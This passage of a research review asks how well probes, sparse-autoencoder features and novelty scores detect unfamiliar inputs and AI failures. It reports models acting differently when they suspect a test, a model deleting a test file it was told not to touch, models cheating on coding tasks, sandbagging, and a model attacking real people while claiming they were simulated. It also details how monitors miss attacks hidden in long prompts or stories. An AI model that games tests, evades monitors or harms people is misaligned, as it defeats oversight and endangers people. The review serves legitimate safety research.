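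Features that are reliable on familiar text can also fail after a shift. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations from Gemma 2 9B. They tested both under eight covariate shifts, such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often generalised worse. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation, where it did not fire on the phrase at all.

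A classifier might also fail because it relies on irrelevant features. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model rank features by relevance and removed those that seemed spurious. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC after the shift by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the main problem was the features. SAE classifiers did better in earlier Anthropic results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, matching or slightly outperforming raw-activation classifiers on synthetic biology questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this kind of advantage disappears against a stronger classifier on raw activations.

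The results are less one-sided for abstract concepts. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the passages used to find them, the best features were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a linear probe on raw activations. Accuracy varied widely for both on other kinds of question, with the features doing poorly on yes-or-no questions and the probe on questions about celebrities. Good features existed for some of the new questions, but a search using only the original passages didn't find them. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original passages but didn't beat the best single feature on other questions.

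A feature that stops firing can be useful to a novelty detector. When a text changes from English to French, the living-room feature becomes inactive and the code changes, which a score like SAID's could register. But the change of language would have triggered that alarm, and the model may handle French well. A safety monitor that used the feature to detect its concept would raise no alarm when the text changed to French.

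## Do language models represent that something is unfamiliar?

All the novelty scores described so far come from calculations made outside the model. A language model might also compute something similar internally, because a signal that a name is unfamiliar would help it decline questions it can't answer. Several models have features that activate on names they can recall nothing about, and changing those features changes the models' answers. Activations also differ between tests and ordinary use, though it is less clear what that difference represents. Neither is a general signal that an input is outside the training distribution.

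### Names a model knows and names it doesn't

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models could supply facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

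They then looked for SAE features that respond to unknown names. Each feature's score is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which feature $j$ fires at the last token. A feature that fires on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.65. To avoid choosing a feature that works only for films, say, they scored each feature separately on the four types of name and picked the one whose lowest score was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

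The unknown-name feature fires on "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature fires on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Every word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the unknown-name feature can't just be detecting rare words. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-name features fired more often on these and known-name features less often, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

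### Changing the signal

A feature can go along with ignorance without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the activation $x$ while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha d.$$

They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of name and also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, but strengthening this feature led it to make up an answer.

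The added steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and such a large change might have effects that never occur in normal use. Another test avoids this problem by altering the model's weights so that no component can write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply in that test. Steering had weaker effects on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by blocking access to facts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of the model's heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature reduced their attention even for known names.

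The model's statements were less informative than its features. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### How a made-up answer gets through

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They approximate parts of the model with 30 million features, trace which features influence which others on a given prompt, and check the result by suppressing features in the original model.

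According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku declines questions by default, unless "known entity" features, which fire on familiar names, suppress the refusal. This mechanism could in principle work without a separate signal of unfamiliarity, much as Dietterich and Guyer proposed for image classifiers. But Haiku, like Gemma, also has features that fire on unknown names. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model made up an answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

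Recognising a name and recalling a fact about it are separate steps, and errors can arise when a model does the first but not the second. Suppose a scientist's name occurs often enough in the training data to activate the known-entity features, but the model never learned where she was born. The features suppress the refusal, the model still has to produce a next word, and it names a plausible city. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that many hallucinations arise this way. It is hard to tell how many, because their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present only cases where it worked.

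### Recognition, novelty and error

Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by whether the model answered correctly, so their features track what the model can recall rather than what its training data contained. A village might appear in that data several times and still count as unknown. The features could therefore help where novelty scores don't, such as with a question about an obscure person's birthday, because the model may have a feature that fires on the person's name.

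A model can still give a wrong answer about a familiar name. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. The post also notes that the original steering experiments used only English.

Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors. They excluded refusals and compared activations just before the model's correct and incorrect answers. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature predicted errors moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.732. It also activates on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it probably represents missing information in general and may activate on ordinary text.

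### Does the model detect a test?

A model might also register that a whole situation is artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test results will be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

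Models can often identify tests when asked. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the models told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

Other researchers look for the distinction in activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses as a probe the difference between a model's average activations on test prompts and on prompts from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar probes to models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and finds that the probes work better on larger models.

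Such a probe may detect only that a prompt looks like an exam question. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and real chatbot requests as examples of ordinary use. She then had another model rewrite the requests to look like benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. She also trained a "paired" probe on both tests and ordinary requests, each in both benchmark and chat formats. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

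| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly follows a prompt's layout more than its style, since rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect. The paired probe has probably learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. It gets every first line of a dialogue right, although nothing in those lines indicates that they come from a benchmark. The test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, which would make the source easy to recognise. Devbunova concludes instead that the paired probe learned the difference between tests and ordinary use.

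### What models write and what their activations show

Heidari and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of format by computing their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested it on six models, using real chatbot conversations and prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. For every model, the probe separated the conversations from the benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at one or more layers, although at several layers it did worse than guessing. The conversations and the benchmark also differ in topic, style and length, so the matched pairs don't completely rule out a superficial explanation.

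The models rarely wrote anything about being tested. GPT-5.4 rated their responses to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test), and gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe's score also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model and layer.

That correlation could never have been very high, because nearly all the ratings were the same. If a share $p$ of responses receives a rating above 0, even a probe that ranks them perfectly can reach a correlation of only about

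$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

The maximum was about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often ($p = 0.061$) and about 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least ($p = 0.0017$). The link still looks weak, because a random direction in the activations did as well or better for four of the six models.

Steering activations towards the "evaluator" side, by contrast, raised the average rating by about 0.2 points in one model and 1.5 in another. This direction can therefore make a model write about being tested, but the result doesn't establish that the direction normally causes such writing.

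How often a model comments on something can also change for unrelated reasons. Comments about being tested were about 30% more frequent in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings. Anthropic attributes most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them.

### Unspoken suspicion in Claude

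Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview looks for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic simulated conversations designed to elicit misbehaviour and removed those that mentioned testing. It then used an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in ordinary language, at the start of each of the model's responses. Signs of awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the response, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

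In one conversation, a simulated credit-union customer hinted at suicide. The model offered crisis resources and, in its written reasoning, treated the customer as a person in distress. The verbaliser's description of the model's activations during this exchange included the phrase "This is an AI safety test scenario".

As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' real coding sessions and found signs of awareness in only seven (roughly 0.3%). The difference is large, but the simulated conversations involved shutdowns, crimes and personal crises, while the control consisted of programming. The verbaliser may therefore be responding partly to dramatic subject matter. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

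The company's tools also disagree. A probe computed from prompts with and without an explicit mention of a test was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser. In one training task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser described concern about a grader, but the SAE's active features included some for rule-breaking and none for graders. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser in this case and suspects the SAE is too small to have learned a grader feature. That may be right, but the verbaliser's descriptions are generated text and could also be wrong.

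Suppressing these representations gives better evidence that they matter. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened directions associated with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model wrote less about being tested and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic had found a similar pattern in previous models.

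Anthropic found internal evidence of test awareness connected to a specific choice by the model in 43% of conversations with the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

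A small experiment on a related model gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. They also don't show what the models would have worked out unaided, because the added line told them about the test.

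### When a test looks familiar

A model may identify a test because it has learned about many similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found copies or close equivalents of benchmark questions throughout one model's training data. Heidari and colleagues found that Olmo 3 separated tests from conversations before it was trained as an assistant, although that training strengthened the signal.

Meta's Muse Spark is a more explicit example. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that in safety tests by Apollo Research, the model's written reasoning contained the names of Apollo and METR, another organisation that tests AI systems, and the phrase "classic alignment honeypots" to describe the scenarios. A honeypot is a situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. The model must have learned in training about this type of test and the people who run it, so a novelty score might rate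 such a scenario as quite ordinary.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also only useful as a signal if it is less common outside tests. A model that suspected a test in almost every conversation would usually be right during tests, but its suspicion wouldn't help anyone distinguish tests from real conversations.

A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also be wrong when real people are at risk. During a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking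 would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

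## Can a probe be trusted after the data change?

Devbunova's standard probe misclassified reformatted requests as tests, and nothing in its scores showed that anything had changed. Similarly, some probes for deception and for harmful requests still work well on new data and others fail almost completely, but their outputs look much the same in both cases.

### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers collect activations from one layer of a finished model and label each one, with $y = 1$ if the property of interest is present and $y = 0$ if it is not. For a long response, they often average the activations of all its tokens first. The probe turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

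$$p(h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction, and $b$ shifts the score up or down. Training adjusts both to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\big],$$

which is large if the probe gives low probabilities to the correct labels. The sum covers only the training examples, so nothing in it rewards caution about other activations.

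Suppose activations have two coordinates, and training a probe produces $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The probe gives the activation $(1, 0)$ a probability of 88%. It gives $(1, 100)$ the same probability, even if the second coordinate never exceeded 1 in the training data, because changes at right angles to $w$ don't affect its output. It gives $(10, 0)$ a probability two billionths below 1. A probe can therefore be most confident about an activation far outside its training data. A Mahalanobis distance could flag both $(1, 100)$ and $(10, 0)$, but an ordinary probe doesn't compute one. A deception probe classifies activations as honest or deceptive, and has no third output for activations its training examples don't cover.

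### From role-play to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) applied this method to lying, using scenarios in which a language model has a reason to deceive. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* describes such probes as generalising surprisingly well from a few examples of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used four of the same data sets to test how well a probe transfers from one scenario to the others, and found large differences.

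The researchers trained their probe on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to role-play scenarios that gave it a chance to lie. GPT-4o labelled 172 responses deceptive and 59 honest, and the researchers dropped another 140 as ambiguous. They then applied the probe to three new settings. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information. In the second, the trader has already hidden its use of inside information and must say whether it used any. In the third, called sandbagging, the model is instructed to do badly on some tasks deliberately.

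Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on labelled examples from each new setting to check whether the activations contained the necessary information, as Garrepalli did with his oracles. These probes used only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. The first two columns of numbers are AUROCs.

| New setting | Role-play probe | Probe trained on the new setting | Components that transfer |
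|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the cover-up | 0.874 | 0.950 | 8 |
| Reporting the trade | 0.706 | 0.936 | 15 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 14 |

The information was present in every setting. The role-play probe did badly on two of them because it had learned a direction that separates lies from honest answers mainly in role-play.

The last column shows the results of a search for components that would have worked better. Starting with none, the search repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new setting. The probe's weights still came from role-play, and only the choice of components used the new labels. With an average of 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to one trained on the new setting, reaching 0.929 for reporting the trade and 0.832 for sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on both.

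The role-play probe had relied on almost none of these components. Of its 15 most heavily weighted components, the search chose only one for reporting the trade, one for sandbagging and none for confirming the cover-up. Yoo and Skapars conclude that a transferable subspace exists, but the search found a different subspace for each setting. The two insider-trading settings share no chosen components, although both involve concealing the same kind of trade. The result is therefore weak evidence for a single direction that represents deception in general.

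The search also needs labels from the new setting, which a monitor's operator wouldn't have. As a substitute, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. Restricting the probe to those 19 raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for reporting the trade, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging.

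Several of the chosen components contrast denial or hedging with openness. That contrast would help identify a trader covering up a crime, but a sandbagging model can simply give a wrong answer, which may be why the improvement on sandbagging was so small. All these results come from one layer of one model, with one source of training data.

Even the good scores may overstate how well these probes detect deception. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* points out that if researchers have to prompt a model to deceive, a probe may detect traces of the prompting. In the sandbagging data, for example, a probe could do well by picking up which tasks the instructions mention. The post adds that probe scores differ between models even when the models are honest, so a threshold chosen on one model may not suit another.

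### Which changes break a probe

A probe often still works when the subject changes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones across five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. A probe trained on statements like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could therefore help to recognise a false statement about who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.

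The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. The questions covered ordinary subjects, but the biography gave the model a social reason to say something false.

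The probes also scored about 0.55 on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers labelled the true statements in this set as lies, because those statements went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked only factual truth would therefore score near 0, and one that tracked the researchers' notion of honesty would score near 1, so the result fits neither. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

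A probe can respond more to phrasing than to meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, with accuracy above 98% on familiar data. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on such data. At its chosen threshold, however, it flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a collection it had not been trained on, and 5.4% of the harmless requests in another new collection.

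To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful words in requests but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences. After GPT-4o rephrased sentences from two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17%. Certain words also caused false alarms, as in "How to kill a Python process". When asked directly, three of the language models themselves classified at least 96% of harmful and harmless requests correctly.

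The probes' high accuracy on familiar data was weak evidence that they detected harmfulness, because a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well. Each probe was also trained on only one harmful and one harmless collection, with at most about 500 examples of each, so the easiest differences to learn were probably incidental ones between the two collections.

### Length, architecture and broader training

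Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks, but 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of ordinary code.

Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a prompt contains an attack of 1,000 tokens that each score 5, and another 899,000 tokens that each score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe may therefore score the attack tokens correctly and still miss the attack.

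The researchers' preferred probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It also applies a small neural network to each activation, so it is not linear. Neither probe was trained on long prompts. The table gives the share of attacks each one missed.

| Type of attack | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% |
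| Inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as a story by Gemini | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The new architecture almost eliminates the problem with length but barely helps with attacks rewritten as stories. Its success also depends on careful design. A version that used the highest score of any single token missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training an attention-based probe directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

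The other main defence is broader training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that good generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that one probe trained on every kind of truth and lying in their study worked well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. A good common direction therefore existed, but training a probe on a single kind of lie does not favour it.

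Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, report the most encouraging result of this kind. They divide misalignment into 18 indicators, each a narrower element of the model's thinking, and train linear probes to detect these rather than one probe for misalignment as a whole. The training data are automatically generated multi-turn conversations. On benchmarks outside the training distribution, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 across five kinds of misbehaviour, about the same as a strong language model acting as a judge, and raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations.

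This is much better than the role-play probe's 0.606 on sandbagging, but the two studies used different tests, so the 18 indicators may not account for the difference. Varied training conversations could have produced much of it. An average over known kinds of misbehaviour also doesn't show how well the probes would detect a kind that the indicators leave out.

### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

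The directions of two probes can explain why one of them fails on the other's data. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between them, but activations vary far more along some directions than others, and an angle treats them all alike. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, instead weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the new data:

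$$\mathrm{MCS}(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}.$$

Here $u$ is the old probe's direction, and $v$ is the direction of a probe trained on the new data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the new examples.

Across three language models and 24 data sets, a straight-line fit using this similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in the old probe's AUROC on new data in every condition. A fit using the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The researchers also derived the relationship mathematically, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative examples and roughly normal scores within each class. When the new probe separates the classes very well, their formulas give an AUROC of 0.5 for a similarity of 0 and about 0.79 for a similarity of 0.5.

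A monitor can't use this as an alarm, because computing $v$ requires labelled examples from the new setting. Anyone who has those could measure the old probe's AUROC directly, or train a better probe. The researchers suggest finding $v$ without labels, but leave this to future work.

### Can a probe abstain?

The obvious remedy is to add a novelty score, which measures how far an activation is from the probe's training data. When the score is too high, the monitor ignores the probe and passes the case to a person or a slower check. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Wang, Wei and colleagues found that activations for unfamiliar collections formed their own clusters. But no published experiment appears to have tested this with a linear probe on a language model. The closest work either uses a different kind of probe or uses the novelty score differently.

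The Gemini system sends a case to a language model when the probe's score falls between two thresholds, which happens about 8% of the time. The combination makes fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. This rule catches ambiguous scores, but it would not send on a strange activation with an extreme score, like $(10, 0)$ in the earlier example.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, built a probe that separates uncertainty caused by a vague category from uncertainty caused by too few examples. In their example, only about 60% of people say an olive is a fruit, and more examples of fruit wouldn't settle the question because the category is vague. A person who has seen one "blicket", an olive in a martini glass, may be equally unsure whether an olive on a tree is a blicket, but more examples would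 help. An ordinary probe could output 60% in both cases.

A Gaussian process probe considers many possible classifiers instead of choosing one set of weights. Near its labelled examples the plausible classifiers agree, and far away they differ. Leaving out a term for noise, the variance of their scores for an activation $h$ is

$$v(h) = k(h,h) - k(h,H)\,K^{-1}\,k(H,h),$$

where $H$ contains the labelled activations, $k$ measures the similarity between activations, and $K$ holds the similarities among the labelled ones. If $h$ resembles none of them, the second term is zero and the variance stays at its initial, maximum value. The probe can then abstain.

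This variance detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best standard methods, including Mahalanobis distance. However, the unfamiliar images were random noise, which made the test very easy, and the networks were image models. A simpler approach was to train 100 linear probes on different samples of the data and measure their disagreement, but this was less reliable. When the researchers randomised labels so that the correct probability was 50%, these ensembles still gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Wang, Ku and colleagues call a probe "confidently ignorant" if it gives such extreme probabilities without enough evidence.

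The nearest test on language models comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They used guard models, which are entire language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, so these are much larger than a linear probe. The training data deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, scheming and lies about the use of software tools. The researchers then added a novelty score to the guard model's score:

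$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x).$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't make the monitor worse at catching familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The monitor counts a strange enough conversation as unsafe, whatever the guard model's verdict, rather than abstaining. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

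| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance helped most with jailbreaks, raising the share caught from 46.3% to 64.7%. It helped little with the failures that the guard model almost always missed, raising the share caught from 0.6% to 2.7% for lies about missing tools and from 0% to 1.8% for deliberately insecure code. An ensemble of five guard models caught slightly fewer failures than one alone, because its members nearly always agreed.

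The Swahili conversations were translations of ordinary, safe conversations. The combined monitor flagged almost all of them and almost none of the insecure code, so the novelty score evidently responded more to language than to danger. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the novelty detector's training data fixed most of the problem, and Feng and colleagues argue that developers could do the same for other harmless novelties. That works once someone has noticed the alarms and confirmed that they are false, and the next unfamiliar language or format might need its own examples.

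Letting a probe abstain on unfamiliar inputs might not reliably remove its errors. The role-play probe worked fairly well on traders confirming a cover-up, and a strict novelty check might discard those correct answers along with the wrong ones on sandbagging. The check could also miss errors if the activations stay within the familiar range but their relation to the label changes, as may happen when a model lies to please a user. A fair test would compare the number of errors in the answers the probe still gives with the number left after withholding as many answers at random.

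## Do internal signals add anything to watching inputs and outputs?

In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding an activation distance to a guard model helped only slightly more than adding perplexity, which can be computed from output probabilities alone. In other comparisons too, activations often predict failures well on their own but add little to a detector that already makes good use of a model's inputs and outputs. They have helped more in some tests of predicting what a particular model will do, and they can take much less compute to use.

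### What activations can add

A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain any information about the input's novelty that the input itself lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states this formally. Let $O$ be everything that a behavioural detector can use, and let $A = f(O)$ be the activations that a fixed model computes from it. Any rule $h$ that uses the activations is then also a rule that uses $O$:

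$$h(A) = h(f(O)).$$

An ideal behavioural detector would therefore do at least as well as any internal one. But the argument allows detectors of unlimited complexity, including one that contains a copy of the whole model. Real detectors are far simpler and learn from a limited number of examples, so activations may still help them.

One reason internal signals can help is that the model may already have learned what a detector would need to know. To tell from a prompt alone that "Wilson Brown" is not a real basketball player, a detector would have to know many names. Gemma 2 has learned them, and a probe can use the model's feature for unknown names. Activations also depend on how a particular model processes an input. If two models receive the same question about an obscure village and only one can recall the answer, a detector that sees only the question can't tell which model will make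 an error.

A high score for an internal detector doesn't establish either benefit, because the same information might be available from the model's output. The better test is incremental. Researchers train one detector on the behavioural information $B$ and another on $B$ together with the activations $H$, then compare them on the same cases:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}(B + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(B).$$

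*Conditional probing* (2021) describes an earlier version of this test, and Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim propose judging deception probes in a similar way in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. Comparing $H$ alone with $B$ alone can be misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a detector that uses its outputs catches 60 of them while one that uses its activations catches 40. The activations add nothing if those 40 are among the 60, but if they are the other 40, the two detectors together catch every error.

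### Two driving networks

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) applied the incremental test to two networks. LaneSegNet uses images from seven cameras to draw a map of nearby lanes. The researchers counted a frame as a failure if LaneSegNet's lanes were on average more than half a metre from the real lanes they matched. VAD plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and its main failure was a path that differed from an expert driver's by more than two metres on average.

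For LaneSegNet, the behavioural detector used 167 numbers that describe the finished map, such as the lengths and curvature of the lanes and the network's confidence in them. For VAD, it used only 24 numbers, describing the car's current state, the driving command and the planned path. The internal detectors were probes trained on labelled failures. The table gives AUROCs.

| Failure | Activations | Behavioural | Both |
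|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes more than 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path more than 2 m off | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path more than 1 m off to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding activations to the map detector changed its AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Averaged over five training runs with different random starting points, the change was +0.0061 (−0.0158 to 0.0273). Combining the two detectors' final scores instead of their inputs gave +0.0069 (−0.0021 to 0.0151). All three intervals include zero, so the data don't establish a gain, though a small one is possible. Combining the scores also made little practical difference. After an operator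 discarded the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.86% of the remaining frames were failures with the behavioural detector and 32.78% with the combined scores.

For VAD, adding activations produced no statistically significant improvement on any failure in the incremental test, and the score fell slightly in most cases. Extra information can't harm an ideal detector, so the lower scores probably reflect chance or the difficulty of learning from 512 additional numbers. A detector that combines the two sources better might still benefit from the activations.

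Advani and colleagues also tested novelty scores, which don't learn from examples of failure. On map generation, the best one reached 0.729, so unusual activations went with worse maps. On planning, failure meant a path more than two metres off or a new collision. There, the score for novelty in the camera images reached 0.500, no better than guessing, and the score for novelty in the network's overhead view of the scene reached 0.526, barely better than guessing.

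The same test shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The probe on planning activations scored 0.844, higher than a detector that used the car's state and the driving command (0.753) or one that used the planned path and the command (0.815). But a detector that used the state, path and command together outscored the probe, at 0.900.

The researchers measured the path's error from the planned path, which was also one of the behavioural detector's inputs, so the detector may have had an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the comparison on the last two failures in the table: passing close to a pedestrian, which depends on where the pedestrian will be, and touching the road boundary, which depends on where the boundary is. The behavioural detector had neither location, so it couldn't compute the labels. It still matched the probe on the pedestrian failure and outperformed it on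 the road boundary failure, where adding activations again produced no resolved gain.

For errors in direction, both internal and behavioural detectors had mostly learned to recognise turns rather than individual failures. These errors mostly occur in turns, so the driving command alone detected them with a score of 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, every detector was close to chance.

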